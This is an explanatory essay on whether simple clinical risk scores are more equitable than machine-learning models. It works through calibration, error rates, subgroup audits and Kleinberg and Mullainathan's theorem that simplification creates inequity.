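# Are simple clinical risk scores more equitable than machine-learning models, or only less visibly inequitable?

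## What clinical risk scores are and how unequal performance is measured

A clinical risk score is a formula or point system that uses a few facts about a patient to estimate how likely they are to have a disease, or to die or fall seriously ill within a given period. Doctors use scores to decide who gets a drug, a scan, an intensive care bed or a donated organ. Some scores, such as CURB-65 for pneumonia, fit on a card. CURB-65 gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and being 65 or older, and the total indicates how likely the patient is to die. Other scores need a calculator, but they still use few inputs and the same weights for every patient.

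Machine-learning models now do some of the same jobs as simple clinical risk scores. Researchers often ask whether these models perform worse for groups such as women, ethnic minorities or people in poor districts, but they ask this less often about the older scores. Simple scores may be more equitable, or their failings may just not have been measured. To find out which, researchers first need to define what counts as performing worse.

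### From a cohort to a threshold

UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infection in feverish children aged 2 to 23 months, is an example of how developers usually build a risk score. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) traces its history. About 7% of feverish children under two who come to emergency departments have a urinary tract infection. Children that young cannot urinate on request, so getting a sample promptly requires a catheter. Catheters are uncomfortable, so doctors want to know which children have a high enough risk of infection to justify using one.

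The developers began with a cohort, a set of health records for children whose eventual diagnosis they knew. For the 2018 version they chose five yes-or-no inputs: whether the child was under 12 months old, was a girl or an uncircumcised boy, was Black, had a fever above 39°C, and had no other apparent source of fever. They then fitted a logistic regression, which has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₅x₅

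Here p is the probability of infection, each x is 1 or 0 depending on the answer, and the b's are weights fitted to the cohort. Rounding the weights to whole numbers can give a bedside point score. Five yes-or-no answers allow at most 32 combinations, so this formula can produce at most 32 different probabilities. Two children with the same five answers get the same probability, however much they differ in other ways.

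The last step is choosing a treatment threshold, which is a medical judgement about which mistakes are worse. UTICalc recommends a urine sample when the probability of infection is 2% or more. At that threshold, the 2018 version identified about 95% of infected children but spared only about 35% of uninfected children the catheter. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. By the same reasoning, a threshold of 2% means accepting up to 49 unnecessary catheterisations for each infection found.

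Researchers first tried to model the risk of death after a heart attack in the 1960s, according to *Application of Modern Clinical Risk Scores in the Global Assessment of Risks*, and some of the scores that followed were based on expert opinion as well as earlier studies. The Framingham Heart Study, which followed residents of one Massachusetts town, modeled risk in people who had not yet fallen ill. Guidelines now group patients by their ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. *Innovative Approaches to Assess Intermediate Cardiovascular Risk Subjects* lists the groups as low (under 5%), borderline, intermediate and high (20% or more). The Pooled Cohort Equations are one of the formulas used to calculate this risk.

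Clinical risk scores fit the aims of evidence-based medicine, the movement to base care more on research findings than on habit or seniority. A score lets clinicians use the results of a cohort study at the bedside and weigh several factors "empirically rather than intuitively", in the words of *Influence of research evidence on the use of cardiovascular clinical prediction rules*. A junior doctor can also apply it before a senior one arrives.

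*A matched-pair cluster design study protocol*, written for a trial of a rule about neck injuries, describes the separate studies needed to derive a rule, validate it on new patients and show that using it changes care. Many rules never got past derivation. Many also did badly in new populations, either because the developers had fitted them too closely to the original data or because the rate of disease was different. The same problem can occur within a single hospital, because a subgroup with a different rate of disease is statistically a new population.

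### Where machine learning begins

A machine-learning model also learns from a cohort, but its form is more flexible. Boosted trees, for example, add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Such a model can learn from the data that a high fever matters more at one age than at another. In the plain logistic regression above, a high fever shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every child unless the developer adds an exception. Machine-learning models can also take hundreds of inputs, while a score takes five.

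Logistic regression falls between simple scores and machine learning. It has fixed weights, like a score, but a computer fits them to data, as it does for a neural network. Most people would call a logistic regression with five inputs a simple score, but that name no longer fits one with three hundred inputs and a long list of interactions, and there is no clear cutoff between the two. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) groups regression with machine learning under "predictive AI", while other reviewers of medical AI exclude logistic regression as a mere linear score. Anyone who compares "simple" with "machine-learning" tools has to choose where to divide them, and the result can depend on that choice.

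Measures of performance do not depend on the kind of formula that produced the risk estimate. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) assume no particular kind in their analysis in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*. An audit, which measures performance in each subgroup, needs only the estimates, the outcomes and the group labels, so there has never been a technical obstacle to auditing a score from the 1980s.

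### Discrimination, calibration and error rates

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

Discrimination here means the ability to rank patients by risk, not prejudice. It is measured by the C statistic, which is the share of all possible pairs of one woman with cancer and one without in which the woman with cancer has the higher estimate. For yes-or-no outcomes, the C statistic equals the AUC or AUROC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; ADNEX scored 0.91. The C statistic depends only on the order of the estimates, so dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though nobody would then reach the threshold for cancer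 surgery.

Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. Its simplest measure is the calibration ratio, which is predicted events divided by observed events. A value above 1 means the model overestimated risk. The ADNEX probabilities added up to about 353 cancers, but there were 434, a ratio of 0.81 (Van Calster and colleagues report the inverse, 1.23). A stricter test checks agreement at each level of predicted risk. For example, about 8% of patients with an estimated risk of 8% should have the outcome. The strictest test requires agreement for every combination of inputs, which no real model achieves. Checking calibration separately in each subgroup falls between these last two tests in strictness.

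Error rates can be calculated only after a threshold is set. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX missed 20 of the 434 women with cancer (5%) and flagged 164 of the 460 without it (36%). Researchers often report the complements of these rates, which are sensitivity (95% of women with cancer were flagged) and specificity (64% of women without cancer were not). All four rates are calculated separately for women with and without cancer, but a doctor using the model does not yet know which group a patient is in. Predictive values are calculated separately for flagged and unflagged women. Of the 578 flagged women, 414 had cancer, a positive predictive value of 72%. Of the 316 women below the threshold, 94% did not have cancer, and this percentage is the negative predictive value.

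Another measure, net benefit, accounts for how bad each kind of mistake is. It is the share of all patients who are true positives minus a penalty for false positives, which is their share of all patients multiplied by the odds at the threshold (1 to 9 when the threshold is 10%). At this threshold, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman the more extensive operation, so using the model is equivalent to finding about 14 extra true positives per 1,000 women.

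Poor calibration is often easy to repair through recalibration, which adjusts a model's outputs until predicted risk matches observed risk. A single adjustment for everyone cannot improve discrimination because it does not change how patients are ranked, but separate adjustments for each subgroup can, because they change how patients in one group rank relative to patients in another.

### Right on average, wrong for both groups

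Suppose a score predicts a risk of 8% for each of 1,000 patients, 500 in each of two groups. The true risk is 4% in one group and 12% in the other. A guideline recommends treatment at a risk of 10% or higher.

The score predicts 80 events, and 80 occur, 20 in the lower-risk group and 60 in the higher-risk group. The calibration ratio is 1 overall, but 2.0 in the lower-risk group and 0.67 in the higher-risk group. Nobody gets treatment, because the predicted risk of 8% is below the 10% threshold. That is the right decision for the lower-risk patients, whose true risk is also below 10%, but the wrong one for all 500 higher-risk patients, whose true risk of 12% qualifies them for treatment under the guideline.

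Most of the obvious checks would miss this. All the patients have the same score, so the C statistic is 0.5 in both groups. The error rates are also equal, because the score misses every event and raises no false alarms in either group. Treatment rates are equal too, since nobody is treated. An auditor could find the problem by checking calibration within each group, or by calculating the net benefit of treating each group. Treating everyone in the higher-risk group would produce 60 true positives and 440 false positives. If each false positive counts as one-ninth of a true positive, the 440 count as 49, leaving a net gain of 11. The same calculation gives a net loss of 33 for treating the lower-risk group.

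Recalibrating within each group, to 4% and 12%, gives everyone the right treatment and raises the overall C statistic from 0.5 to 0.64. But this requires knowing which group a patient belongs to, or having an input that tracks it, and the makers of a short score may have left that information out.

In this deliberately stark example, the harm arises because the treatment threshold falls between the estimated risk and the true risk. With a threshold of 20%, the same miscalibration would have changed nobody's treatment. A poor calibration ratio is therefore a reason to check the thresholds in use, but it does not by itself show that patients were harmed.

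Researchers have tended to skip calibration. In the literature that *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024) surveys, they often compared accuracy and error rates between groups but assessed calibration only nine times.

### Why the criteria collide

When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, a score cannot perform equally well for them on every measure. This problem became widely known through a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, commercial software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists showed that its error rates were worse for Black defendants, and its makers replied that its calibration was similar for Black and white defendants. In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) apply the problem to health care with a small numerical example. A test sorts 100 people in each of two groups into high and low risk, and the outcome rate is 20% in one group and 30% in the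 other.

| Group | Cases flagged | Non-cases flagged | Outcome rate if flagged | Outcome rate if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% outcome rate | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 30%, with the same error rates | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| 30%, with the same meaning of a flag | 91% | 39% | 50% | 6% |

If the error rates match, a flag means a 50% risk in one group and a 63% risk in the other. For a flag to mean the same risk in both, the false alarm rate in the higher-risk group has to rise from 20% to about 39%. This conflict arises because the odds of the outcome among flagged people equal the odds in the whole group multiplied by the ratio of sensitivity to the false alarm rate. With the error rates in the table, that ratio is 4, so odds of 0.25 (a 20% rate) become 1 and odds of 0.43 (a 30% rate) become 1.71. Only a test that makes no mistakes could have the same error rates in both groups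 and also give a flag the same meaning in both.

A well-calibrated model can have the same sensitivity and specificity, at a single threshold, in two groups with different outcome rates. Paulus and Kent write that this is never possible, but Petersen and colleagues call that general belief a misreading of the theorems, and the numbers in the table support them. Suppose a score is calibrated in both groups and gives people in one a risk of 50% or 6%, and people in the other a risk of 63% or 10%. At a threshold of 30%, its error rates are also equal. But the label "high risk" cannot mean the same thing in both groups, since it corresponds to a 50% risk in one and a 63% risk in the other. A doctor loses that difference unless the score also shows the probability. Many simple scores deliver little more than the label, and a score needs some information that separates the groups before it can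 report four probabilities instead of two.

A risk score can have both equal calibration and equal discrimination across groups, and Petersen and colleagues treat the pair as the proper test of a fair score. That test is well suited to tools meant to inform, but not necessarily to tools that allocate something scarce.

### Decisions that ration something

Paulus and Kent distinguish between non-polar and polar decisions. In a non-polar decision, such as whether to take a statin, patient and doctor both want the most accurate estimate available, because one that is too high leads to needless pills and one that is too low leads to a preventable heart attack. In a polar decision, one end of the scale is better for the person being scored, whether or not the score is accurate. Someone who needs a liver wants a high place on the list, and a parent being screened for child abuse wants a low score.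 People's claims conflict in these decisions, and accuracy does not settle whose claim should prevail.

For non-polar decisions, they argue, the model only needs to be accurate in every group. Leaving out an input that predicts the outcome, even a sensitive one such as race, makes the estimates less accurate, often most of all for minorities, because the weights are fitted mostly to the majority. For polar decisions, an accurate model may still be unfair. Petersen and colleagues describe a score that gives every patient's true risk and ranks patients equally well in two groups, but one group's share of the patients selected by a cut-off can still be far above or below its share of the patients who go on to have the outcome.

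Paulus and Kent see two ways of dealing with rationing. One is to check the results and correct the allocation if it is too unequal, which requires agreement on how unequal is too much. The other is to check the inputs and admit only well-established causes of the outcome. The second approach gives a good procedural reason to prefer simple scores. A flexible model with hundreds of inputs can reconstruct a patient's race from the rest of the record even when race isn't an input, while anyone can see what a five-input formula uses. But any input can correlate with race, as Paulus and Kent concede, and a short list of well-established causes can still produce a very unequal allocation.

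*Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024) still uses this distinction. It presents 31 items of guidance, agreed on by a panel of 14 experts and built around the difference between shared decisions, such as whether to have a prostate biopsy, and rationing, such as organ allocation. The distinction is less clear in practice. One formula for kidney function helps doctors both to set drug doses and to rank people for transplants, so the same error can matter in different ways.

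### The state of measurement

Matos and colleagues searched the literature from 2014 to 2024 and found 63 fairness metrics in 42 studies. Only 19 had been designed for health care, and only one, a version of net benefit for subgroups, addressed whether decisions benefit patients. More than half of the metrics depended on a threshold, often one with no clinical rationale. Studies rarely gave confidence intervals, although estimates for minority groups are often imprecise because the groups are usually small. Combined groups, such as elderly Black women, are smaller still.

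A risk score's accuracy can become more equal across groups without a clear change in benefit to patients, as happened with UTICalc. In 2022 its developers dropped race from the inputs and added the duration of the fever and any history of urinary infection. Anderson and colleagues found that the gap in sensitivity between Black and other children shrank significantly. Among the children whose recommendations they charted, the advice on catheterization changed for 34 of 112 Black children, mostly towards doing it, and for 43 of 180 others, mostly towards not doing it. But the expected value of the decisions, calculated from the costs of treatment and complications, barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. The difference in that value between the racial groups fell from 0.015 to 0.007, which was not statistically significant. I would not take this as proof that the change did nothing for equity,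 because the difference roughly halved, the sample was small, and the developers altered three inputs at once.

All these measures except the share of patients flagged also assume that the label, the recorded outcome, is accurate. Paulus and Kent give the example of thyroid and breast cancer, which doctors diagnose more often in affluent communities partly because they look harder for them there. A model that predicts diagnoses will steer screening towards people who already get plenty of it, and its calibration will look excellent when checked against the same diagnoses. Ladin and colleagues warn that the usual performance measures cannot detect this kind of error. Detecting it requires outside knowledge of how the records were produced.

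### Three possible answers

Simple scores could be more equitable than machine-learning models because their lists of inputs are short and visible. This argument is strongest where the score is used to ration a scarce resource. An audit would support it only if it compared both kinds of tool on the same patients and found smaller gaps between groups, or a fairer allocation, under the simple score.

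Simple scores could instead be about as inequitable as machine-learning models and only less examined. Carruthers and colleagues argue along these lines, claiming that simple models are blind to inequity. Supporting this view would take evidence that performance gaps between groups are of similar size in both kinds of tool, and that simple scores have been checked for them less often. There has been some neglect, since *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that recent, prominent work on cardiovascular and COVID-19 risk models rarely used fairness metrics at all. But the lack of an audit doesn't show whether a score is equitable.

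Simple scores could be less equitable than machine-learning models because they omit the inputs that would distinguish a patient with an 8% risk from one with a 12% risk. For this to be true, the simple score must perform worse than the model within subgroups when both predict the same label in the same people.

The answer may depend on what "more equitable" means. Suppose a simple score has a C statistic of 0.70 in two groups, and a machine-learning model has 0.90 in one and 0.80 in the other. The simple score is more equitable if that means having the smaller gap between groups, but the model performs better for both groups. Matos and colleagues favor a minimum acceptable performance for every group over parity regardless of the consequences. That seems right for non-polar decisions, since no patient gains from a worse estimate of someone else's risk. In rationing, the gap itself matters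 because moving one patient up the list moves another down.

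## The claim that simple models are blind to inequity

Carruthers, Straw and colleagues (2022), a University College London group that includes the neurologist Parashkev Nachev, argue that simple scores only look more equitable because nobody can see where they fail. In *Representational ethical model calibration*, they describe the simple models of evidence-based medicine as "not more equitable but merely blind" to the inequities they may commit.

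Their subject is epistemic equity, which concerns the knowledge behind a decision. Guidance is epistemically equitable if it is as accurate as it can be for every kind of patient. Where nothing outside medicine's control limits that accuracy, equity means equal accuracy. Where something does, such as a disease that behaves more erratically in old age, equity means that every group falls equally short of the best accuracy attainable for it. Carruthers and colleagues accept that access, money and culture also make care unequal, and they set those causes aside. Their argument runs as follows:

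1. A simple model describes patients with a few parameters and treats all other differences between them as noise.
2. The studies that test simple models average over large populations, just like the studies that produced the models.
3. If a model is less accurate for some kinds of patient, neither sort of study will reveal it.
4. Flexible models of rich data describe patients in finer groups, defined by several characteristics at once, and this makes unequal accuracy visible and repairable.
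5. Medicine should therefore evaluate all its models for equity, simple or complex, and the intuitive decisions of clinicians too.

Averages can hide large differences between patients. In *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke*, a later paper from the same group, Giles, Foulon and colleagues (2025) give the example of a treatment that helps half of all patients and harms the other half equally. Its average effect is zero, and a bigger trial would only measure that zero more precisely. Checking one characteristic at a time can also miss differences. Carruthers and colleagues imagine a model that is unusually accurate for young women and unusually inaccurate for elderly women, so a comparison by sex alone shows no difference between women and men.

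### Fifty clusters of patients

Carruthers and colleagues demonstrated their method on UK Biobank, a large British cohort study, using 150,000 complete records to train a model and 50,000 to validate it. The model predicted HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, from inputs such as age, sex, smoking, ethnicity, deprivation, body fat and past illnesses. They left diabetes diagnoses out of the inputs. The model was a neural network with three hidden layers and 753 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

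Its root mean squared error was about 6.1 units on both sets of records, on a scale where 48 is the threshold for diagnosing diabetes. The normalised error was 0.169. The authors then split the records by sex, smoking and deprivation.

| Group | Normalised error, training | Normalised error, validation |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.152 | 0.151 |
| Men | 0.186 | 0.187 |
| Non-smokers | 0.162 | 0.161 |
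| Smokers | 0.176 | 0.177 |
| Less deprived | 0.156 | 0.158 |
| More deprived | 0.187 | 0.185 |

On the validation records, the error was about 24% larger for men than for women and 17% larger for the more deprived half of the sample.

To find less obvious groups, they trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each record into a few numbers and reconstruct the record from them. They used two numbers, which placed each person as a point on a flat map, with similar people close together. They then used a clustering method to divide the map into fifty groups. Accuracy varied more across these groups than by sex, smoking or deprivation, and it was lower in the worst clusters than in any group in the table.

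Finally, Carruthers and colleagues tried to repair the model. They labelled the clusters with above-median error "under-served", oversampled the people in them by repeating their records in the training data, and retrained the network. Over ten runs, validation error fell by an average of 0.027 in the under-served clusters, but rose by 0.081 in the other clusters and by 0.042 overall. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone is equal, fell from 0.160 to 0.147. But the average drop of 0.012 had a standard deviation of 0.032, so ten runs are not enough to distinguish it from no change. Men and women still had unequal errors. The researchers offer oversampling only as an illustration, and say that a good repair would not make the model worse for anyone.

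They also acknowledge that the clusters "were not well-separated". The usual index of separation fell as they added clusters, and they chose fifty to get varied groups with enough people in each. In statistical tests, the five largest of the badly served clusters differed from everyone else in age, blood pressure, body mass index and HbA1c. But any group formed by dividing patients according to their characteristics is likely to differ from the rest in those characteristics, so the tests do not show that the clusters are real kinds of patient.

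### An audit of a neural network

Carruthers and colleagues found unequal errors in a neural network, then made their claim about simple models in the discussion without testing one. The comparison would have been easy. The size of the network implies about 20 inputs, so a linear regression on the same data would have had about 21 weights, and they could have audited it with the same fifty clusters. The experiment gives a reason to check simple scores, because accuracy was unequal even on an easy task with plenty of data, but it does not indicate what the check would find.

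Differences in how common diabetes is could also explain the gaps in the table. HbA1c varies much more among people with diabetes, partly because treatment works better for some than for others, and the network was not given information on who had the diagnosis. In these data, diabetes was more common among men, smokers and the more deprived, the groups for which the network made larger errors. The paper normalised the errors to allow for groups with more variable outcomes, but its figures imply a divisor of about 36 (6.1 divided by 0.169), which looks like an average HbA1c level and not a measure of spread. Dividing by an average would remove little of the difference between groups.

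By their own definition, the experiment does not establish epistemic inequity, even in the neural network. Groups may differ in accuracy without inequity if each is equally close to its best attainable accuracy, and nobody estimated that limit for any group. Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, concede that disease may be harder to predict in one sex. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) makes the stronger point that equal performance across subgroups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately reflect real-world disparities. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* adds that differences in performance do not all have the same ethical weight.

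Flexible models can still be useful for auditing simple scores, though this is not quite the use Carruthers and colleagues had in mind. If a flexible model and a simple score predict the same outcome in the same patients, the accuracy the flexible model reaches on new patients in a group is attainable for that group. A simple score that falls far short of that accuracy for women but only slightly short for men is epistemically inequitable, even if its raw accuracy is the same for both. An auditor can make this comparison without using the flexible model to guide treatment.

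### What a short list of inputs leaves out

In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) audited both simple and complex models. Using data from 30,510 patients in GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks that recruited in the early 1990s, they fitted six models of the risk of death within 30 days. Two were logistic regressions with two inputs, age and Killip class (a bedside grading of heart failure). The other four, each with 17 inputs, were two more logistic regressions, a generalised additive model (a regression that allows curved effects) and a random forest (which averages many decision trees).

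The same audit then covered all six. For each patient characteristic, the method orders patients by that characteristic and compares the running totals of predicted and actual deaths. It splits the patients on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of a mismatch, using shuffled data to rule out chance, and repeats the search within each part. No one has to specify the groups in advance. Most of the groups it found were defined by three or more characteristics, which supports Carruthers and colleagues' warning about checking characteristics one at a time.

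The six models performed similarly overall, with C statistics from about 0.78 to 0.82 and generally good calibration. These overall measures concealed a weakness of the two-input models, which tended to have more and larger errors within subgroups. The 17-input logistic regressions had errors in the same milder range as the random forest's, so the improvement seems to have come from the extra inputs rather than from a flexible form. But even the fullest regression underestimated deaths in a group of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and took a long time to get relief. Neher and Wolfson call such estimates exploratory because the audit selected the groups for their apparent errors, although many of the patterns recurred in held-out patients.

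Giles and colleagues report a much bigger advantage for detailed descriptions, but in simulated trials. Using 4,119 scans of real strokes, they simulated which functions each stroke had impaired and which of two treatments would work, and made both depend on exactly where the damage lay. Under favourable conditions, models given 50 numbers describing the damage chose the right treatment with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Models given only whether the stroke affected the front or back circulation scored 0.52. Their low score was almost guaranteed, because the simulation made the right treatment depend on details they were not given. If stroke treatments do work like this, choosing between them from crude descriptions will give many patients the wrong one. Giles and colleagues say this becomes inequitable when the errors fall on a distinct group, but they break their main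 results down by impaired function and not by age, sex or ethnicity.

The criticism that evidence-based medicine discards individual variation is also unfair. The National Academy of Medicine's *Caring for the Individual Patient* (2019) reports on a workshop about how treatment effects differ between patients, and *Personalized evidence based medicine* reviews regression methods for predicting those differences. A risk score also tries to distinguish between patients, and a better criticism is that it does so using only its own inputs.

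### Four senses of "visible"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "visible", which can mean at least four things.

Visibility can mean that people can read the formula, and simple scores do better in that sense. Anyone could see that the 2018 version of UTICalc gave a weight to being Black, and could object. But reading a formula does not reveal how accurate it is. A score can be too high for one group and too low for another even when nothing in its formula looks suspicious.

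"Visible" can also mean measurable, and in this sense the two kinds of tool don't differ, because the same audit works on both. Carruthers and colleagues say their framework applies to any model, conventional or machine-learning. In their experiment, an autoencoder produced the map of patients, and the network that predicted HbA1c had no part in it. The map could even come from a different dataset with no recorded outcomes. Flexible methods help the audit by suggesting groups that nobody had thought to check, but the model being audited can be a simple risk score.

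A third meaning is that someone has measured the inequity. Straw and colleagues reviewed 60 papers on machine-learning models for heart failure and found that only three highlighted sex differences in performance and none looked at race or ethnicity. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a 2026 review, found that only 8 of 121 studies explicitly reported on equity in their models. Most of these models, like the older scores, were not examined for inequity, whatever attention algorithmic bias gets in general.

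Finally, the kind of visibility that matters most to patients is whether somebody can find an inequity and repair it. Carruthers and colleagues link repair to complex models, but their own group's results are mixed. Straw and colleagues rebuilt random forests from the literature on a dataset of 299 heart failure patients. The models missed 36% of deaths among women and 28% among men. After the researchers balanced the training data by sex, the models missed 85% of deaths among women and 67% among men. In a second dataset, on coronary artery disease, balancing cut the share of missed cases from 25% to 5% in women but only from 13% to 12% in men, so the models then missed a larger share in men. A method designed to improve fairness narrowed the gap in missed cases from 0.28 to 0.19 in the coronary data, with some loss of accuracy, but barely changed it in the heart failure data.

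Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Equitable modelling of brain imaging by counterfactual augmentation*. They altered brain scans to resemble those of people of a different age or sex and added them to the training data. This improved both accuracy and equity in tests where they had deliberately created the imbalance. The result fits a point Carruthers and colleagues make about their own failed repair, that shifting a model's emphasis from one group to another tends to worsen its performance for the first group, while new information can improve it for both.

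Regression can also use new information. *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups* (2024) adapts linear regression to predict better for small groups while keeping the formula interpretable. *Subgroup-aware suicide risk prediction via functionally adaptive interaction regularized regression* applied the approach to suicide risk, and the adapted regression had the smallest gaps between groups in 10 of 15 comparisons. Sometimes refitting a regression may be enough, without a neural network. In *Predicting Australian Adults at High Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Mortality*, the Framingham score caught 16% of cardiovascular deaths among women and 66% among men, while a newly fitted logistic regression caught 84% of those among women. Some of that gain may reflect where the threshold fell.

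### The case for simple scores

One advantage of simple scores, even if they are blind to inequity, is that many of their inputs depend little on earlier access to care. A nurse can record the age, breathing rate and blood pressure of anyone who arrives at a hospital. A model with hundreds of inputs may also use past tests, prescriptions and diagnoses. People who have struggled to see a doctor have fewer of these, so the model can learn to treat a sparse record as a sign of good health. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of models for cardiac surgery, warns that flexible models may absorb and amplify historical inequities in access more than short regressions do. The mechanism is plausible, but the review says only that this may happen. A short score that uses previous diagnoses has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

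A simple score also applies one rule to everyone, and any patient can check that the doctor added up the points correctly. This procedural fairness has some value, especially when the alternative is a decision nobody can reconstruct, but the rule can still be wrong for a whole group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue mathematically that simplification itself harms equity, which is a separate claim from saying that simple models are blind to inequity.

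Simple models are also easier to check. The 2018 version of UTICalc has so few possible outputs that an auditor can list them all and compare each with what happened to the children who received it. A hospital can also run a simple formula almost anywhere. Ko, French and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism*, note that their hospital's record system can run a logistic regression directly, while boosted trees and neural networks need an external cloud service. Recalibration is usually easy too, but it has to be done separately for each group. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* describes a single adjustment for all patients that improved overall calibration but widened the differences between groups.

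Perhaps the best argument for simplicity comes from Carruthers and colleagues, who concede that flexible models can be more fragile and that a sudden failure in one subpopulation could worsen disparities. A formula with five fixed weights has fewer ways to fail badly in a group that was poorly represented in its development data.

Ko and colleagues' results give this some support. They trained several kinds of model on 132,330 hospital stays to predict blood clots, and tested them on 62,546 later stays. Logistic regression had a C statistic of 0.894, and the others ranged from 0.886 to 0.900. The neural network's predictions were too extreme overall and within subgroups, while logistic regression stayed well calibrated in most groups. Logistic regression also ranked Black and Hispanic patients by risk slightly more accurately than boosted trees or the neural network did. However, all the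 models could use 82 inputs, so the results support using a plain formula but don't show that one with only a few inputs would do as well.

Simple formulas can also fail abruptly. *Transferring healthcare risk prediction models between Medicaid populations* tested models on people in Virginia covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. A logistic regression fitted elsewhere and not adapted to Virginia had the widest racial gap in error rates of any model tested. Among the 53 Native American patients in the test data, it flagged 92% of those who did not have the outcome. Models adapted to Virginia had much smaller racial gaps overall, but two of the models tested caught only 20% of true cases among those 53 patients. The comparison is uneven because the logistic regression was the one that got no local data, although scores are commonly used in new places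 without adjustment.

Even when researchers compare models on the same patients, neither kind is reliably more even. *A Responsible Framework for Assessing, Selecting, and Explaining Machine Learning Models* reports C statistics for predicting stroke in people with type 2 diabetes. Boosted trees reached 0.77 in men but only 0.65 in women, while a penalised logistic regression reached 0.71 in men and 0.73 in women. By race, the boosted trees reached 0.72 for Black patients and 0.70 for white patients, while the regression reached 0.69 and 0.70. Anyone who cares most about the worst-served group would choose the regression when comparing by sex but the boosted trees when comparing by race.

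## A mathematical argument that simplification harms equity

Comparisons on particular datasets cannot settle whether simplicity itself harms equity or whether some simple models are just badly made. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan prove that when one group is disadvantaged, some more complicated rule will always choose better candidates than a simple one and give that group a larger share of places. They mostly had hiring, lending and college admissions in mind, but their model fits any decision that gives a limited number of places to the people who rank highest, such as giving scarce intensive care beds to the patients most likely to survive.

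### Patients, cells and averages

In the model, each patient has a set of features, such as the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. Each patient also has a true value, which in this case is the chance of surviving if given a bed. The true value depends only on the features, so two patients with identical features have the same chance whichever group they belong to. D is disadvantaged because fewer of its members have the features that go with a high chance. Formally, whenever patients of kind x have a higher true value than patients of kind y,

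(number of A patients of kind x) / (number of D patients of kind x) > (number of A patients of kind y) / (number of D patients of kind y)

In other words, the ratio of A patients to D patients rises with every step up in survival chance.

A simple score uses only some of the features. It groups patients who match on those features into cells and assigns each cell the average true value of its members. Beds go to the highest-ranked cell first, and if a cell has more patients than there are beds left, its patients are chosen by lottery.

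Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule by its efficiency and its equity, which they define as the average true value of the people selected and D's share of those people. To count as better than another, a rule must do at least as well on both measures for every possible number of places, and strictly better on both for at least one number of places.

### Twenty beds

Suppose one cell of a simple score holds 150 patients. Of the 100 in group A, 60 have a survival chance of 0.8 and 40 have a chance of 0.4. Of the 50 in group D, 20 have a chance of 0.8 and 30 have a chance of 0.4. The score gives all 150 patients the same value, and the hospital has 20 beds for them.

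| How the hospital fills 20 beds | Average survival chance | D's share of beds |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all 150 patients | 0.613 | 33% |
| High-chance D patients first | 0.80 | 100% |
| A patients first, knowing only group | 0.64 | 0% |
| Lottery among all high-chance patients | 0.80 | 25% |

The simple score can only offer a lottery. Taking the 20 high-chance D patients first is better on both measures, and still is if the hospital finds more beds. If there are 50 beds and the other 30 are filled by a lottery among the remaining patients, the average chance is 0.67 and D gets 54% of the beds. This illustrates the first theorem, that every simple score has a better alternative.

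The proof takes a few D patients whose true value is above their cell's average, or a few A patients whose true value is below it, and moves them into a cell of their own. It moves only a few because removing many could change the average of the remaining patients enough to alter their cell's rank. If the score already keeps the groups in separate cells, the proof instead corrects cases where the score ranks A patients above D patients with identical features.

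The second theorem covers a decision-maker who has the simple score and also knows each patient's group. In the cell above, A patients have an average chance of 0.64 and D patients 0.56, so a decision-maker who cares only about survival will put all 100 A patients ahead of all 50 D patients. With 20 beds, this saves on average about half a life more than the lottery, and D patients get none of the beds. If the decision-maker knew each patient's true chance, knowing the group would not help, since a chance of 0.8 is the same in either group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, for any score that ignores group and lumps together patients with different true values, adding group makes the score more accurate and lowers D's share.

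They cite a large field experiment on hiring, which found that racial disparities in callbacks increased when some places in the United States stopped employers from asking applicants about criminal records. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record relied more on race.

When a score has very few inputs, group membership can be even more useful than a real cause. In another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, people do well if they have at least two of three favourable features. Suppose groups A and D are equally large, and 90% of A and 10% of D have each feature. If there are places for half of all applicants, 91% of those chosen by any one feature do well, compared with 97% of those chosen by group alone, though group has no effect of its own. A developer limited to a few inputs could therefore have a statistical reason to include race, even when race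 only stands in for things the score leaves out.

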